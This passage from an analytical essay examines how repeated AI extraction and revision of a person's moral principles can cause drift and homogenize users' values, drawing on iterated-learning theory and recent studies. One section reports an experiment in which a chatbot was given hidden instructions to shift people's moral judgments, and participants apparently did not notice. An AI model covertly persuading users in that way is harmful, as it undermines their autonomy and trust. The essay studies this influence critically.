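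Each condition had only two chains, and Perfors and Navarro called the findings preliminary. Their 2014 paper, *Language evolution can be shaped by the structure of the world*, reports a series of experiments with the same conclusion. Nobody gave these participants feedback on their words, but they all saw the same kind of squares, and that kept the chains from ending where the learners' biases alone would have taken them.

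Stored verdicts constrain a moral principle as the squares constrained the words, but only on the questions they bear on. They can't settle the choice between the harm rule and the secrecy rule, however often the model rereads them.

Nor do stored verdicts undo the first round's drift. The person's edits still have to make up the difference, though they now have less to do:

| Share of the gap she restores | Only the principle carries over | Model rereads the ten verdicts |
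|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 55% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 61% |
| 0.50 | 63% | 68% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% |

Both columns show the principle after her edit, and the last column assumes that the model takes only the verdicts as evidence. Storing the verdicts helps most when she pushes back least. It adds 25 points if she approves everything and about four if she restores half the gap.

### More data in every round

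A chain can also keep its starting point without storing it, if each round passes on more data than the last. In *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, Chazelle and Wang (2016) worked out how much more is needed. In their example, a speaker of Quenya, a language invented by J. R. R. Tolkien, teaches it to an English speaker, who teaches it to another, and so on. They prove that if every course is the same length, students will eventually be learning English, but if the courses get longer at the right rate, Quenya can survive forever.

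When there is a limited number of distinct hypotheses, the growth can be very slow. To keep the original hypothesis with probability at least 1 − ε in every round, it is enough for round t to pass on

(4 / d²) × ln(N t / (ε p))

items, where N is the number of hypotheses, p is the original one's prior probability, and d measures how different its data are from those of its nearest rival. Take the earlier example of a strict rule that upholds 90% of promises and a loose rule that upholds 40%. The prior on the strict rule was 40%, and d² works out at about 0.29. To keep the strict rule with 95% probability, 65 verdicts are enough in the first round, 97 in the tenth and 129 in the hundredth.

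If two rules give the same verdict on every case in use, as the harm rule and the secrecy rule do on the first ten, d is zero, and no amount of data will keep one from replacing the other.

A rate that can take any value is harder to preserve. Chazelle and Wang studied this with bell-shaped priors, but the reasoning also works for the promises. With n verdicts, a round loses a share 10 / (10 + n) of the remaining gap. The gap shrinks toward zero if n stays fixed. It also does so if n grows in proportion to the round number, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit. If n grows slightly faster, the sum of the lost shares stays finite and part of the gap remains. For instance, if successive rounds pass on 100, 400, 900, 1,600 and so on, the expected rate never falls below about 73%.

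It would be unreasonable to expect the person to judge that many cases herself. In the principle-only version she doesn't have to, because the model works out the verdicts that her sentence implies, and it can produce a thousand as easily as ten. If the model applied her sentence correctly, this would be an easy way to reduce the drift. But if it applies "grave harm" more loosely than she does, a thousand implied verdicts will repeat the same misreading.

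Chazelle and Wang also considered learners who each pick a random teacher from everyone who came before, including the original speaker. For the bell-shaped priors, each learner's course then needs to grow only slightly faster than the logarithm of the round number. An induce-and-revise loop could do something similar by keeping a record of every round and sometimes going back to an early one, as a compromise between reading only the latest principle and rereading the first ten verdicts every time.

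New verdicts from the person herself do more than either. Suppose she judges ten new cases in each round before she sees the draft, and the model reads all her verdicts so far. If she goes on upholding eight promises in ten, the model's drafts come out as follows:

| Verdicts so far | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's draft | 55% | 63% | 68% | 72% | 75% |

The principle now moves toward her view over the rounds. Each added case is a separate judgment, whereas the earlier growth in the number of cases came from double counting. Well-chosen new cases can also distinguish between rules that fitted the first ten equally well.

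*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which chains of eight people took turns playing an unfamiliar video game. Each player had two lives and left a message for the next player. The chains improved at nearly the same rate as individuals with unlimited lives. Players could check the messages against the game, so each chain had fresh evidence at every step. Someone who reads a principle about promises can't check it that way, but she can at least try it on a case that it wasn't written to explain.

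### When the first verdicts are out of date

Stored verdicts prevent drift because they don't change, but that is a drawback if the person changes her mind. Suppose she spends a month between two rounds looking after a sick relative. When she reads the ten cases again, she decides she had underestimated how bad it is to be ill and alone. She would now tell the man to skip his sister's wedding and sit with his colleague, and she changes her mind about three similar cases. This leaves her upholding the promise in four of the ten cases.

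If the model keeps reading her first ten verdicts, it keeps drafting a principle at 55%. Editing the draft halfway toward her new view of 40% brings it down to 47.5%, but the next draft returns to 55% because the stored verdicts haven't changed. If the model read her revised verdicts instead, its draft would be (3 + 4) / 20 = 35%, and editing it halfway toward her view would bring it to 37.5%, much closer to 40%.

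A loop that always returns to a person's first judgments can find the principle behind what she used to think. But it makes it hard for her to express the kind of conversion DePaul describes, even when she has excellent reasons for it.

Replacing the old verdicts risks hiding the model's influence on her. If she had changed the same four verdicts because the model's last three drafts all put preventing harm first, the new record would look the same. The next extraction would then treat the model's influence as her opinion, and no evidence of her earlier judgments would remain.

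It would be better to keep both sets of verdicts, with dates and her reasons for each change, and let her decide which ones the model should use. She could also judge some new cases before seeing another draft. If she lets the promise give way in those as well, and can explain why without using the model's phrases, there is a good case for retiring the old verdicts. This test isn't perfect, because she will still remember earlier drafts. It would work best if she judged some of the new cases before the loop began and set them aside, so that she could later compare her answers with ones that no draft had influenced.

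## How firmly people hold their own view when a model restates it

The endpoints in the previous section depend on how much of the gap between a draft and her own view a person closes when she edits, and on whether her view changes as she does so. That section used invented values for both. Measuring them would require taking the same people through several rounds of extraction and revision, and a search found no experiment that does this.

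The closest study is *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), in which people talked with a system that modeled their individual preferences. One of its studies used the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. The procedure included a "preference construction loop", but only one of the nine participants entered it, and only for one iteration.

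*MM-SCALE* (2026) gives a rough estimate of how often people stand by a single judgment. People and a model each rated how morally acceptable an action was on a five-point scale. When the two ratings differed by at least one point, the system asked the person to reconfirm theirs. This happened 5,284 times, and people changed their rating in 6.9% of those cases.

A single request to reconfirm a rating therefore seldom changes it, but a loop repeats the request every round. If each request had an independent 6.9% chance of changing the rating, about half of the contested ratings would change within ten rounds. The real share would probably be lower, because someone who has confirmed a rating once is likely to confirm it again. However, a fluent principle that contradicts the rating is a stronger challenge than a request to reconfirm it, so it might change more ratings.

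People also change their answers without a model. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) could measure this because its participants decided, in up to five sessions, which of two patients should receive a kidney, and six of the cases came up twice in every session. A test of the extraction and revision loop would need a similar comparison group that judges the same cases repeatedly without a model.

The remaining experiments each cover part of the loop. Some test whether talking with a model changes what people value or how they judge a case, and how long the change lasts. Others have people and models work on the same material and examine whose preferences survive. None of them has a model restate a person's own principle and return it to that person over repeated rounds.

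### Ten minutes with a thinking partner

A model that extracts principles isn't supposed to persuade anyone. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) is therefore the best stand-in for its influence, because it used models instructed not to take sides. The study was preregistered and involved 200 US adults.

Each participant read three real dilemmas that people had posted online. One person had to choose between a better job in another city and a partner who liked where they lived. Another wanted to be a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law. The third was about to move out of a household that relied on his rent and his care for a younger sibling. After each dilemma, participants wrote advice and then answered a different third of Schwartz's 57-question values survey.

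AI was involved only in the second dilemma. Before writing their advice, 150 participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The model was instructed to act as a "thinking partner", helping people reason without recommending anything, and its instructions mentioned no values. The other 50 participants, the control group, read a fixed text of about 350 words that a model had compiled from answers by the same three models.

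Rahman and colleagues scored the survey on a single axis from personal focus to social focus. Personal focus combines openness to change with self-enhancement (achievement and power), while social focus combines conservation (values such as tradition and security) with concern for others. All four groups started slightly on the social side, and the three that talked with a model crossed to the personal side.

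Relative to the control group, personal focus rose by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini, on a survey with answers from 1 to 6. Dividing these increases by the standard deviation of scores at the first dilemma gives effect sizes (d) of 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37. These are about as large as the effects in experiments designed to change people's values. Most of the shift came from higher self-enhancement scores, while raw ratings of concern for others changed little.

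The shift had mostly disappeared by the next task. After the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with a model, the differences from the control group ranged from −0.06 to +0.08, and none was statistically significant. About a third of the narrowing occurred because the control group's score kept rising. The people who had talked with a model had not quite returned to their starting point, but their remaining change can't be attributed to the conversations because the control group had also moved.

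Everyone in the control group read AI-written text, so the comparison measures what a conversation adds to reading and leaves out any effect of the reading itself. People who talked with a model also spent longer on that stage, about 12 to 14 minutes compared with 9 for those who read, so some of the shift may come from the extra time spent thinking about the dilemma. A group that worked without any AI would have helped to separate these explanations.

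It is also unclear whether the shift was toward the models' defaults. Rahman and colleagues suggest it was, because earlier audits found that commercial models favour values common in rich Western countries, but they did not measure the values of the three models in their study. The model that Yun and colleagues used to infer people's values overestimated self-direction, which is also on the personal side. However, self-direction is part of openness to change, and self-enhancement accounted for most of this shift.

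### The model's words in the person's advice

The conversations influenced what people wrote. Rahman and colleagues measured how many of the content words in each person's advice also appeared in the model's messages to that person, and how many appeared in the same model's messages to someone else about the same dilemma. The share was 5 to 7 percentage points higher for the person's own conversation. The longest run of matching words averaged fewer than two content words, so people were picking up vocabulary and ideas rather than copying sentences.

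In an induce-and-revise loop, the model next reads the person's revision. If the person picked up the word "serious" from the model's last draft, nothing in the revision identifies the word as the model's. In this study, however, the amount of language people took from the model did not explain how far their values moved.

Participants rated all three models favourably, but their ratings of quality, trustworthiness and likeability did not significantly predict the size of the shift either. Someone who finds a model's drafts unimpressive may still have been influenced by them.

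Although the groups moved in the same direction, Rahman and colleagues did not detect convergence in participants' advice or in which values they ranked above others. Immediately after the conversations, participants' rankings were, if anything, slightly more varied than those in the control group. By the third dilemma, people who had talked with a model differed less from one another than the control group did in how strongly they favoured some values over others, partly because differences within the control group had grown.

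The study could easily have missed some convergence in the rankings, though. Schwartz arranges values in a circle, so each person's priorities can be represented as a direction and the spread between people measured in degrees. With samples of this size, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a reduction in spread of about 23 degrees. The estimated reduction was 5 degrees, which is compatible with no convergence or a moderate amount.

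The participants were advising strangers, and nobody asked them to defend a principle of their own, so they may have been easier to influence than someone with settled views on promises. But a person working out her own principles may talk longer and disclose more, which Rahman and colleagues suggest could increase the effect.

### When the chatbot is trying to persuade

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave a chatbot hidden instructions to change people's judgments. Their study is a proxy for what happens when a model argues against a person's verdict and the person later returns to the same case.

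Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral eight minor wrongs were, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). In one, a manager promoted a relative who was bad at her job. After rating each case, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the case again. For four of the cases, the chatbot discussed the case and tried to lower ratings above five and raise ratings below five. For the other four, it made small talk, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight cases once more.

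| Conversation | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Small talk | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The strictness row covers only 26 people because the others had no ratings below five for the chatbot to raise. Participants found the two kinds of chatbot about equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that participants were unaware of the attempt to influence them.

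The evidence that the change lasted is weaker than the table suggests. The chatbot always argued toward the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move toward the middle anyway because they are partly due to chance. To test for this, Teng and colleagues split the small-talk cases by whether they had started above or below five. Right after the chat, neither group had changed significantly, so chance is unlikely to explain the immediate shift. Two weeks later, the group that had started above five had also fallen, so some of the lasting leniency would probably have appeared without persuasion.

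Teng and colleagues also report an overall persuasion score, which was still higher for the argued cases after two weeks. This doesn't solve the problem, because any movement toward the middle counts as persuasion in the argued cases, while rises and falls cancel out in the small-talk cases.

Another limit is that the small talk had nothing to do with the wrongs. The result shows that five minutes of chatting about something else leaves a moral judgment unchanged. A neutral discussion of the case might still change it, and Rahman and colleagues' results give some reason to think it would.

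The chatbot had much less effect on people's views on punishment. When it argued for leniency, people rated the wrong as less immoral but did not significantly change how much they wanted to punish the wrongdoer. Someone revising AI-extracted principles could similarly change her verdict on a case without changing her related judgments. One way to notice this would be to ask her about consequences such as blame or apology.

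The leniency conversations moved ratings about a fifth of the way to the midpoint. The chatbot had no target rating, so this is only a loose measure of how far a view can move in five minutes. In the previous section's example, a view that moved a twentieth of the way toward each draft took about twenty rounds to get halfway to the model's default. If it moved a fifth of the way each time, it would fall from 80% to 56%, nearly halfway, in five rounds. A model that only drafts principles may well have less influence per round than a chatbot instructed to persuade.

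### Earlier work on advice and writing assistants

Well before these two studies, researchers had found that models can influence people's opinions. That earlier work is now mainly of historical interest, because much of it used older models and the models openly favoured one side.

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) asked people whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five, after they read advice on the question. The advice influenced their judgments even when it came without an argument. This finding is relevant to a bare draft principle, which also tells a person what to think about a case without giving a reason.

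Writing assistants more closely resemble the loop of extraction and revision, because they put words into a text that the person then treats as her own. Rahman and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote with a model set up to favour one side of a debate. Both their texts and the attitudes they reported afterwards leaned toward that side. In a 2026 study by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, most participants did not notice the influence, and warning them did not reduce it. The same suggestions also changed attitudes more when an interactive assistant made them than when they appeared as static text.

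If warnings don't help, telling a person that the model has defaults may do little to help her resist them. Writing down her view before she reads a draft could still protect it, even if she doesn't notice the draft influencing her.

### How a temporary shift can add up

The fading that Rahman and colleagues found may not make drift less of a worry, because their participants had only one conversation each, while a loop of extraction and revision can have ten rounds in an evening.

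Suppose that each round moves the person's view by s percentage points and that a share k of the shift so far survives until the next round. After n rounds, the total shift is

s × (1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹),

which approaches s / (1 − k) as the rounds go on. With a shift of 2 points per round and 90% surviving, her view would move by 13 points in ten rounds and eventually by 20. If only 10% survived, it would never move by much more than 2 points. What matters is how much of the shift is left when the next draft arrives, even if all of it would be gone by the following morning.

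In Rahman and colleagues' study, participants in the third dilemma had a new problem and no longer had a model to talk to. Either change could have caused the fading, so it may not indicate a low k, even though it happened in the roughly six minutes that the dilemma and its survey took. In a loop, the person keeps thinking about the same promises, and the next draft may repeat the considerations that moved her the first time.

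The loop is more like Teng and colleagues' experiment in that people return to the same cases. Someone who remembers lowering a rating from 7 to 6 may give it a 6 again to be consistent. This could help explain why the change seemed to last in one study and not the other. But the studies also differed in whether the model was trying to persuade and whether researchers measured verdicts or general values, so comparing them can't establish the cause.

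Few experiments can show whether a model's influence accumulates over many conversations. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) tested a longer exposure with 124 participants. Two of its groups discussed 20 moral dilemmas with a model that the researchers had programmed with a moral outlook, and all participants judged the dilemmas alone two weeks later. But the study estimated people's moral inclinations only once per session, from all the dilemmas together, so it can't show whether the influence grew from one discussion to the next.

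A shift can also outlast the state of mind that caused it if someone writes it down. Suppose that after several drafts about preventing harm, the person changes her verdict on the wedding, but would change it back by the next morning. In the revised-judgments version of the loop, the new verdict stays on record as evidence about her values unless she rereads the case and corrects it.

Because the effect fades, she can check her changed verdicts by waiting a day or two and judging those cases again before she looks at any draft. Verdicts that the session changed only temporarily may by then have returned to what they were.

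### Where in a chain a person's work survives

None of the studies of values and verdicts measured how much a person restores when editing a model's text. Li and colleagues came closer with story-writing chains in which people took one role and AI agents took the others. The agents all ran on GPT-4 Turbo, an older model.

Li and colleagues measured diversity as 1 minus the average similarity between a story and others written from the same prompt. Chains made up entirely of AI agents averaged 0.19, and chains made up entirely of people averaged 0.53. With a person in one role, the final stories scored as follows:

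| The person's role | Diversity of the final stories |
|---|---|
| Revising | 0.40 |
| Planning | 0.36 |
| Writing the first draft | 0.28 |
| Reviewing | 0.21 |

Human revising preserved the most diversity, mainly because no AI agent changed the story after the person's last revision. But the difference between revising and planning was not statistically significant, and of the human contributions, the plan best withstood the agents' later work. Stories with a human plan started out about as varied as stories with a human first draft. Over two rounds of AI review and revision, those with a human plan lost 0.04 of their diversity, while those with a human first draft lost 0.08.

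A likely reason is that a plan determines what happens in a story, and the agents mostly didn't change the plot. In the all-AI chains, 44% of the changes that Li and colleagues coded were paraphrases, which changed the wording but not the plot. A contribution that consists of events can survive paraphrasing better than one that depends on particular words. For the person with the promises, the exception for grave harm might survive as an idea but lose its exact threshold.

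Reviewers could only comment on the story, and an AI agent then decided what to do about their comments. The study did not detect more variety in the final stories than in those from chains with no people. When a model extracts a principle and a person revises it, the person should therefore edit the principle herself instead of telling the model what is wrong with it and accepting the next draft. Ideally, she would write her own version before the model's first draft and also make the last edit.

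When people revised AI drafts of stories, their changes raised diversity by 0.23, which is evidence against the idea that people generally accept a model's text unchanged. But they were told to add their own creativity, and a different person filled each role, so nobody was defending an earlier view. Someone reviewing a tidy draft of her own principle has less reason to rewrite it.

### A made-up language with a model

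People can also prevail over a model when neither side makes the final decision. Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (*Shaping Shared Languages*, 2025) had pairs develop a small artificial language. Each partner first learned random made-up labels for pictures that varied in shape, colour and number. The partners then took turns naming a picture so that the other could pick it out from several alternatives. The study included 15 pairs of people, 15 pairs of language models and 15 mixed pairs, with Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model, as the artificial partner.

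Without human partners, the models produced longer labels than people did and more often used one label for several pictures. In the final test, 62% of the models' labels were unique, compared with 84% of those from human pairs. The mixed pairs' labels ended up closer in length and variety to the human pairs' labels than to the models'. This suggests that the model had the smaller pull and adapted more than the person did.

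The partners alternated between naming and guessing, so the experiment can't show whether one role gives a person more influence. It does show that a mixed chain doesn't have to end near the model's preferences. But that result may depend on the task. The model probably had no strong preference among the nonsense words. Its prompt also recorded whether the last attempt to communicate about each picture had succeeded, so a label that confused the human partner counted as a failure. A draft principle that misstates a person's view counts as a failure only if she notices the mistake and corrects it.

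## Whether many users of one model come to hold the same values

The argument's fifth premise is that many people use the same model, and its conclusion is that people whose values started far apart end up close together. Evidence that individuals drift doesn't establish this conclusion, because they could all drift and still differ as much as before.

### Three outcomes for two people

Nadia upholds 80% of promises and Tom upholds 40%. The table shows three hypothetical ways their views might change after each has worked with a model.

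| | Nadia | Tom | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First verdicts | 80% | 40% | 60% | 40 points |
| Each drifts a different way | 90% | 30% | 60% | 60 points |
| Both shift the same way | 70% | 30% | 50% | 40 points |
| The difference shrinks | 68% | 52% | 60% | 16 points |

Only the last row is homogenization. A study that reported just the average would miss it and detect only the common shift in the third row.

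The alternating loop can produce drift, a common shift and homogenization together. Suppose the model's default is 30%, its pull is one half, and Nadia and Tom each close a quarter of the gap between a draft and their own view. By the earlier formula, each person's view has a weight of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4 in the endpoint. Nadia ends at 30 + 0.4 × 50 = 50%, and Tom at 30 + 0.4 × 10 = 34%. Their average falls from 60% to 42%, and the gap between their views shrinks from 40 points to 16.

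The model's default cancels out when we subtract one endpoint from the other, so the remaining gap is 0.4 × 40 = 16 points whatever the default is. If the default were 60%, Nadia and Tom would end at 68% and 52%, as in the last row of the table. The default determines where the group goes, but how alike its members become depends only on the pulls, so a model would make people more alike even if everyone admired its defaults.

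More of the difference between Nadia and Tom survives if the model rereads each person's first ten verdicts in every round. Its drafts then come out at 55% for Nadia and 35% for Tom, a gap of 20 points, whereas in the principle-only loop they settle 8 points apart. If Nadia and Tom each edit their stored-judgment drafts a quarter of the way back, the gap widens to 25 points.

The change is also uneven across users. In the principle-only loop, Nadia moved 30 points, but Tom moved only 6 because he was already close to the default. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) describes a similar concern about value homogenization, that models may reinforce dominant outlooks and marginalize others.

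A shared model can even create differences between users. Suppose two people both start at 80% on promises, but when they edit, one restores half of each gap and the other restores a tenth. They end at 63% and 39% because the first was more willing to edit.

### The same distribution or the same text

These endpoints are averages. What each user actually receives depends on how the model chooses its answer.

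Suppose a hundred people all give the same ten verdicts as Nadia, and the model gives the harm rule four times the probability of the secrecy rule. If the model samples from these probabilities, about eighty people get the harm rule and twenty get the secrecy rule. If it always gives its most probable answer, all hundred get the harm rule, in the same words.

Sampling can preserve variety in a population without preserving anyone's original opinion. In the earlier example of the strict and loose rules, a long chain of samplers holds the strict rule 40% of the time. If half of a large population starts with each rule and everyone approves whatever the model drafts, two people picked at random disagree 50% of the time at the start and 48% of the time after many rounds (2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48). By then, each person's rule is a separate draw from the same distribution, so it no longer depends on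 the rule she started with.

Sampling adds more variety when that distribution is more spread out. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models from more than twenty developers 96 short requests, such as "Name a tree", eight times each. At the usual temperature of 1, "oak" still made up 95% of the answers about trees. WizardLM-2 had more variety to begin with, and its answers became much more conventional when Parikh set the temperature to 0, which is supposed to make a model give its most probable answer. Its typical answer at 1 was one that the other models gave about one time in eight, while its typical answer at 0 was one they gave about half the time. Only 58 of the 105 models became noticeably less varied at 0, so users can't count on a temperature setting to have its intended effect.

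One model's messages to different users can also be very similar. Rahman and colleagues measured how similar a model's messages were across users discussing the same dilemma, on a scale with a maximum of 1. The averages were 0.88 to 0.90 for the models' messages and 0.49 to 0.56 for the users' messages. Part of the difference may come from the study's design, because every conversation opened with the same scripted question. But the prompt that asks for a principle would probably also be the same for everyone in a loop of extraction and revision.

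### Lock-in without a default

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* describes another way people could end up with the same beliefs. The earlier threshold was for one person and one AI, but the full model has one AI and N − 1 people. The AI pools the people's beliefs about the unknown number and broadcasts the result. Each person combines the broadcast with her own measurements, and the AI then pools the new beliefs.

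A trust matrix sets out the trust factor that each participant applies to each of the others. With two people it looks like this:

| | in the AI | in person 1 | in person 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's trust | 0 | λ₁ | λ₁ |
| Person 1's trust | λ₂ | 0 | 0 |
| Person 2's trust | λ₂ | 0 | 0 |

The zeros between the two people mean that they never talk to each other.

The condition for lock-in comes from following some confidence around the loop. Suppose the AI becomes one unit more confident. Each of the N − 1 people adds λ₂ units to her own confidence, and the AI then adds λ₁ times each of those increases to its own. After two steps,

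(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂

units have returned to where one unit started. If this is more than 1, confidence grows exponentially, while the confidence that new measurements justify grows only by a fixed amount per step. The evidence can't keep up, so errors in the early measurements become permanent. In fifteen simulated runs with the product at 1.1, every group settled on a false answer. With the product at 0.9, the groups approached the true one.

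With a hundred people, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough to cross the threshold, and with a million, just over 0.001 is enough. However, *The Lock-in Hypothesis* concedes that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows, and the same could be true of an AI. If the AI averages its users' beliefs instead of counting each as additional evidence, λ₁ is 1 / (N − 1), and the threshold becomes λ₂ > 1 however many users there are. Whether more users make the threshold easier to cross therefore depends on how training combines their views.

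The AI in this model has no prior of its own. It learns from its users and returns what it has learned, so people become alike by reinforcing one another through it. If the initial measurements had been different, the group would have locked in a different answer. A fixed model with defaults instead moves every group toward those defaults and learns nothing from its users. Drift toward defaults could happen in an evening, but mutual reinforcement depends on retraining, so it would have to take months or years.

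The model also suits beliefs about facts better than values. In it, all the participants are measuring the same number, so any difference between them is noise that enough evidence would remove without an AI. Nadia and Tom may value promises differently, so their difference may not be noise.

The equations can cover that case if each person has her own number to measure. Below the threshold, each person's belief then settles at a mixture of her own number, with weight 1 − (N − 1) λ₁ λ₂, and the average of all the users' numbers, with weight (N − 1) λ₁ λ₂. If (N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ is 0.6 and the users' average is 60%, Nadia ends at 68% and Tom at 52%. At or above the threshold, the gap between them closes completely. People with different values can therefore become more alike well before any lock-in, even though the AI favours none of those values.

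### A simulated crowd and a year of real chats

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* also tests the idea with language models in place of people. A hundred copies of GPT-4.1-Nano each received an opinion from a Reddit debate forum. In each round they consulted another copy that was presented as an authority on the topic and had access to the group's opinions. Opinions on whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg betrayed her ideals by not retiring from the US Supreme Court formed two camps at first, but after 200 rounds nearly all were at one end of the scale. The groups also ended near an extreme on the other three topics.

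The prompts made some of this convergence likely. They described the simulated people as keen to learn and the authority as having expertise, and did not allow the simulated people to call the issue complex. Because the same model played both the users and the authority, the simulation can't easily separate mutual reinforcement from drift toward GPT-4.1-Nano's defaults. Running a topic twice, with opposite initial majorities, could help tell them apart. It would support mutual reinforcement if the initial majority won both times, whereas the model's defaults would be the better explanation if the same side won both times.

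The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. The researchers extracted the concepts people mentioned, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured how far apart two randomly chosen concepts were in the tree. They focused mainly on concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

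For those concepts, diversity fell over the year in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. The researchers then checked whether the trend turned downward when a new model version replaced the old one, because the new version might have learned from recent users. On their main measure, it did at all three replacements they could study.

They also followed individual heavy users, which helps rule out a change in who was using the site as the explanation. All six measures of diversity declined after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant, and the decline in the main measure was not (p = 0.07). They call the evidence early-stage because something else could have changed around the time of the updates.

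Even a clear decline might not mean that users' values were converging. Two people who type "abortion" into a chatbot mention the same concept but may disagree about whether it should be legal. A group could also discuss many more topics while its members' opinions on each converged. WildChat is therefore better evidence of what people discuss with a model than of what they believe.

### Alike in writing, less clearly in opinion

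The evidence for homogenization is stronger for writing. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, summarize controlled studies in which generative AI improved people's individual stories or ideas but made them more similar. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites several studies in which people's writing styles converged when they wrote with AI, even with models from different companies.

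A writer can accept a plot or a phrase from a model without adopting its values, though. Rahman and colleagues found a common shift in people's values but detected no convergence in their priorities or advice.

Speech is a more demanding test than writing, because a speaker can't paste in a model's words. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 800,000 podcast episodes screened for unscripted speech. To estimate how common each word would have been without ChatGPT, they used words that had followed similar trends before its release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" was about 44% more common in science and technology podcasts than this estimate. Of the 36 words that GPT models favoured most, 28 became more common.

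They also ran an experiment with 496 people, who played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". A few minutes later, the participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 3% had noticed anything unusual about the chatbot's vocabulary.

Both results show that people pick up a model's words, but neither measures whether people came to differ less. If everyone says "delve" more often, speakers could still differ from one another as much as before. In the experiment, each participant heard a randomly chosen synonym. If half the country used a chatbot that said "mug" more often and the other half used one that said "cup" more often, the same tendency would make the two halves differ more in their word choice.

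The rise of "delve" also reversed, and by the last months of the data its use in science and technology podcasts was about 15% below the estimate. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people began to avoid the word once it became known as a sign of AI writing, and later GPT models also used it less. Other words, such as "meticulous", stayed common. People may find it much harder to notice that a preference for preventing harm came from a model, because many of them would have found that preference reasonable anyway.

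### A model that agrees with each user

We have assumed so far that the model has the same default for everyone. A model that adapts to each user would homogenize users' values less. Rahman and colleagues cite research finding that the values models express in real use partly mirror the user's.

Suppose the model predicts a rate for each person halfway between its usual 30% and that person's own rate. It then predicts 55% for Nadia and 35% for Tom. With the same pulls as before, they end at 65% and 37%, a gap of 28 points instead of 16. If the model's predictions matched their own rates exactly, they would stay at 80% and 40%, keeping the full 40-point gap.

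A model that mirrors each user perfectly does not make their values more alike, but reflecting with it loses much of its purpose. Nadia may have upheld the promise to attend the wedding without thinking about how it feels to be ill and alone, and nothing would prompt a model that has adopted her view to raise the point. If she takes its agreement for a second opinion, as the jurors did with their neighbours' votes, she also becomes more confident in a view that nobody has tested.

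A stored profile makes it even harder for her to change her mind. Suppose a month of nursing a relative has lowered Nadia's rate to 40%, as in the earlier example, but the model still predicts 80% for her. If she restores a quarter of each gap, the principle settles at 64%, 24 points from her new view. With the ordinary default of 30%, it would have settled at 34%, 6 points away. That default happened to be close to her new view, but the example shows how an outdated profile can act as a prior based on a person's past views. She would differ from Tom as much as ever, partly because the model was still using an opinion she had given up.

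*The Lock-in Hypothesis* argues that personalization merely replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones, but its threshold suggests that the small ones are harder to lock in. If a hundred people share a model and all the trust factors are 0.2, the product is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4, well above the threshold of 1. If each person has a separate model that learns from nobody else, the product for each pair is 0.04. A model with only one user would presumably have a trust factor above 0.2 for that user, but the product of the pair's two trust factors would still have to exceed 1 for lock-in.

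Recommender systems have personalized content for much longer than chatbots have. Some studies found that they create echo chambers and others did not, and *The Lock-in Hypothesis* notes that reviews of the research have not reached a definite conclusion.

### Whether rival models restore variety

If people used models with different defaults, their principles would not all move toward the same place. Suppose two people who both uphold 80% of promises restore a quarter of each gap, one with a model whose default is 30% and the other with a model whose default is 60%. They end at 50% and 68%. Their principles vary more than if they had shared a model, but the difference comes from the products they chose, since they started with the same view.

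Rival models may not differ much. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models open-ended requests and found that different models often produced strikingly similar answers. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that Jiang and colleagues compared these similarities with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which would be low anyway. Answers to the same request resemble one another even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, one of the original study's similarity thresholds. The original pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some extra similarity remained. Nobody can say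 how unusual that is without a comparable set of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues also found more than two groups of metaphors, but they don't dispute that one metaphor dominated. In their own sample of newer models, about 80% of the answers used the river metaphor.

Parikh's study used one-word answers, which avoids the problem of measuring similarity because two answers either match or don't. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of all the models' answers. When models didn't give the most common answer, they often gave the same alternative. For example, 91% of the condiments named other than "ketchup" were "mustard". Parikh concludes that someone who consults three assistants is drawing three samples from nearly the same distribution.

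He also compared the models with American students who had listed examples of the same categories about twenty years earlier. Across 20 categories, the models' most common answer made up an average of 69% of their answers, while the students' most common answer made up an average of 36% of their first responses. The comparison is rough because the students had a slightly different task and came from a narrow group, but a more varied group of people would probably have widened the difference.

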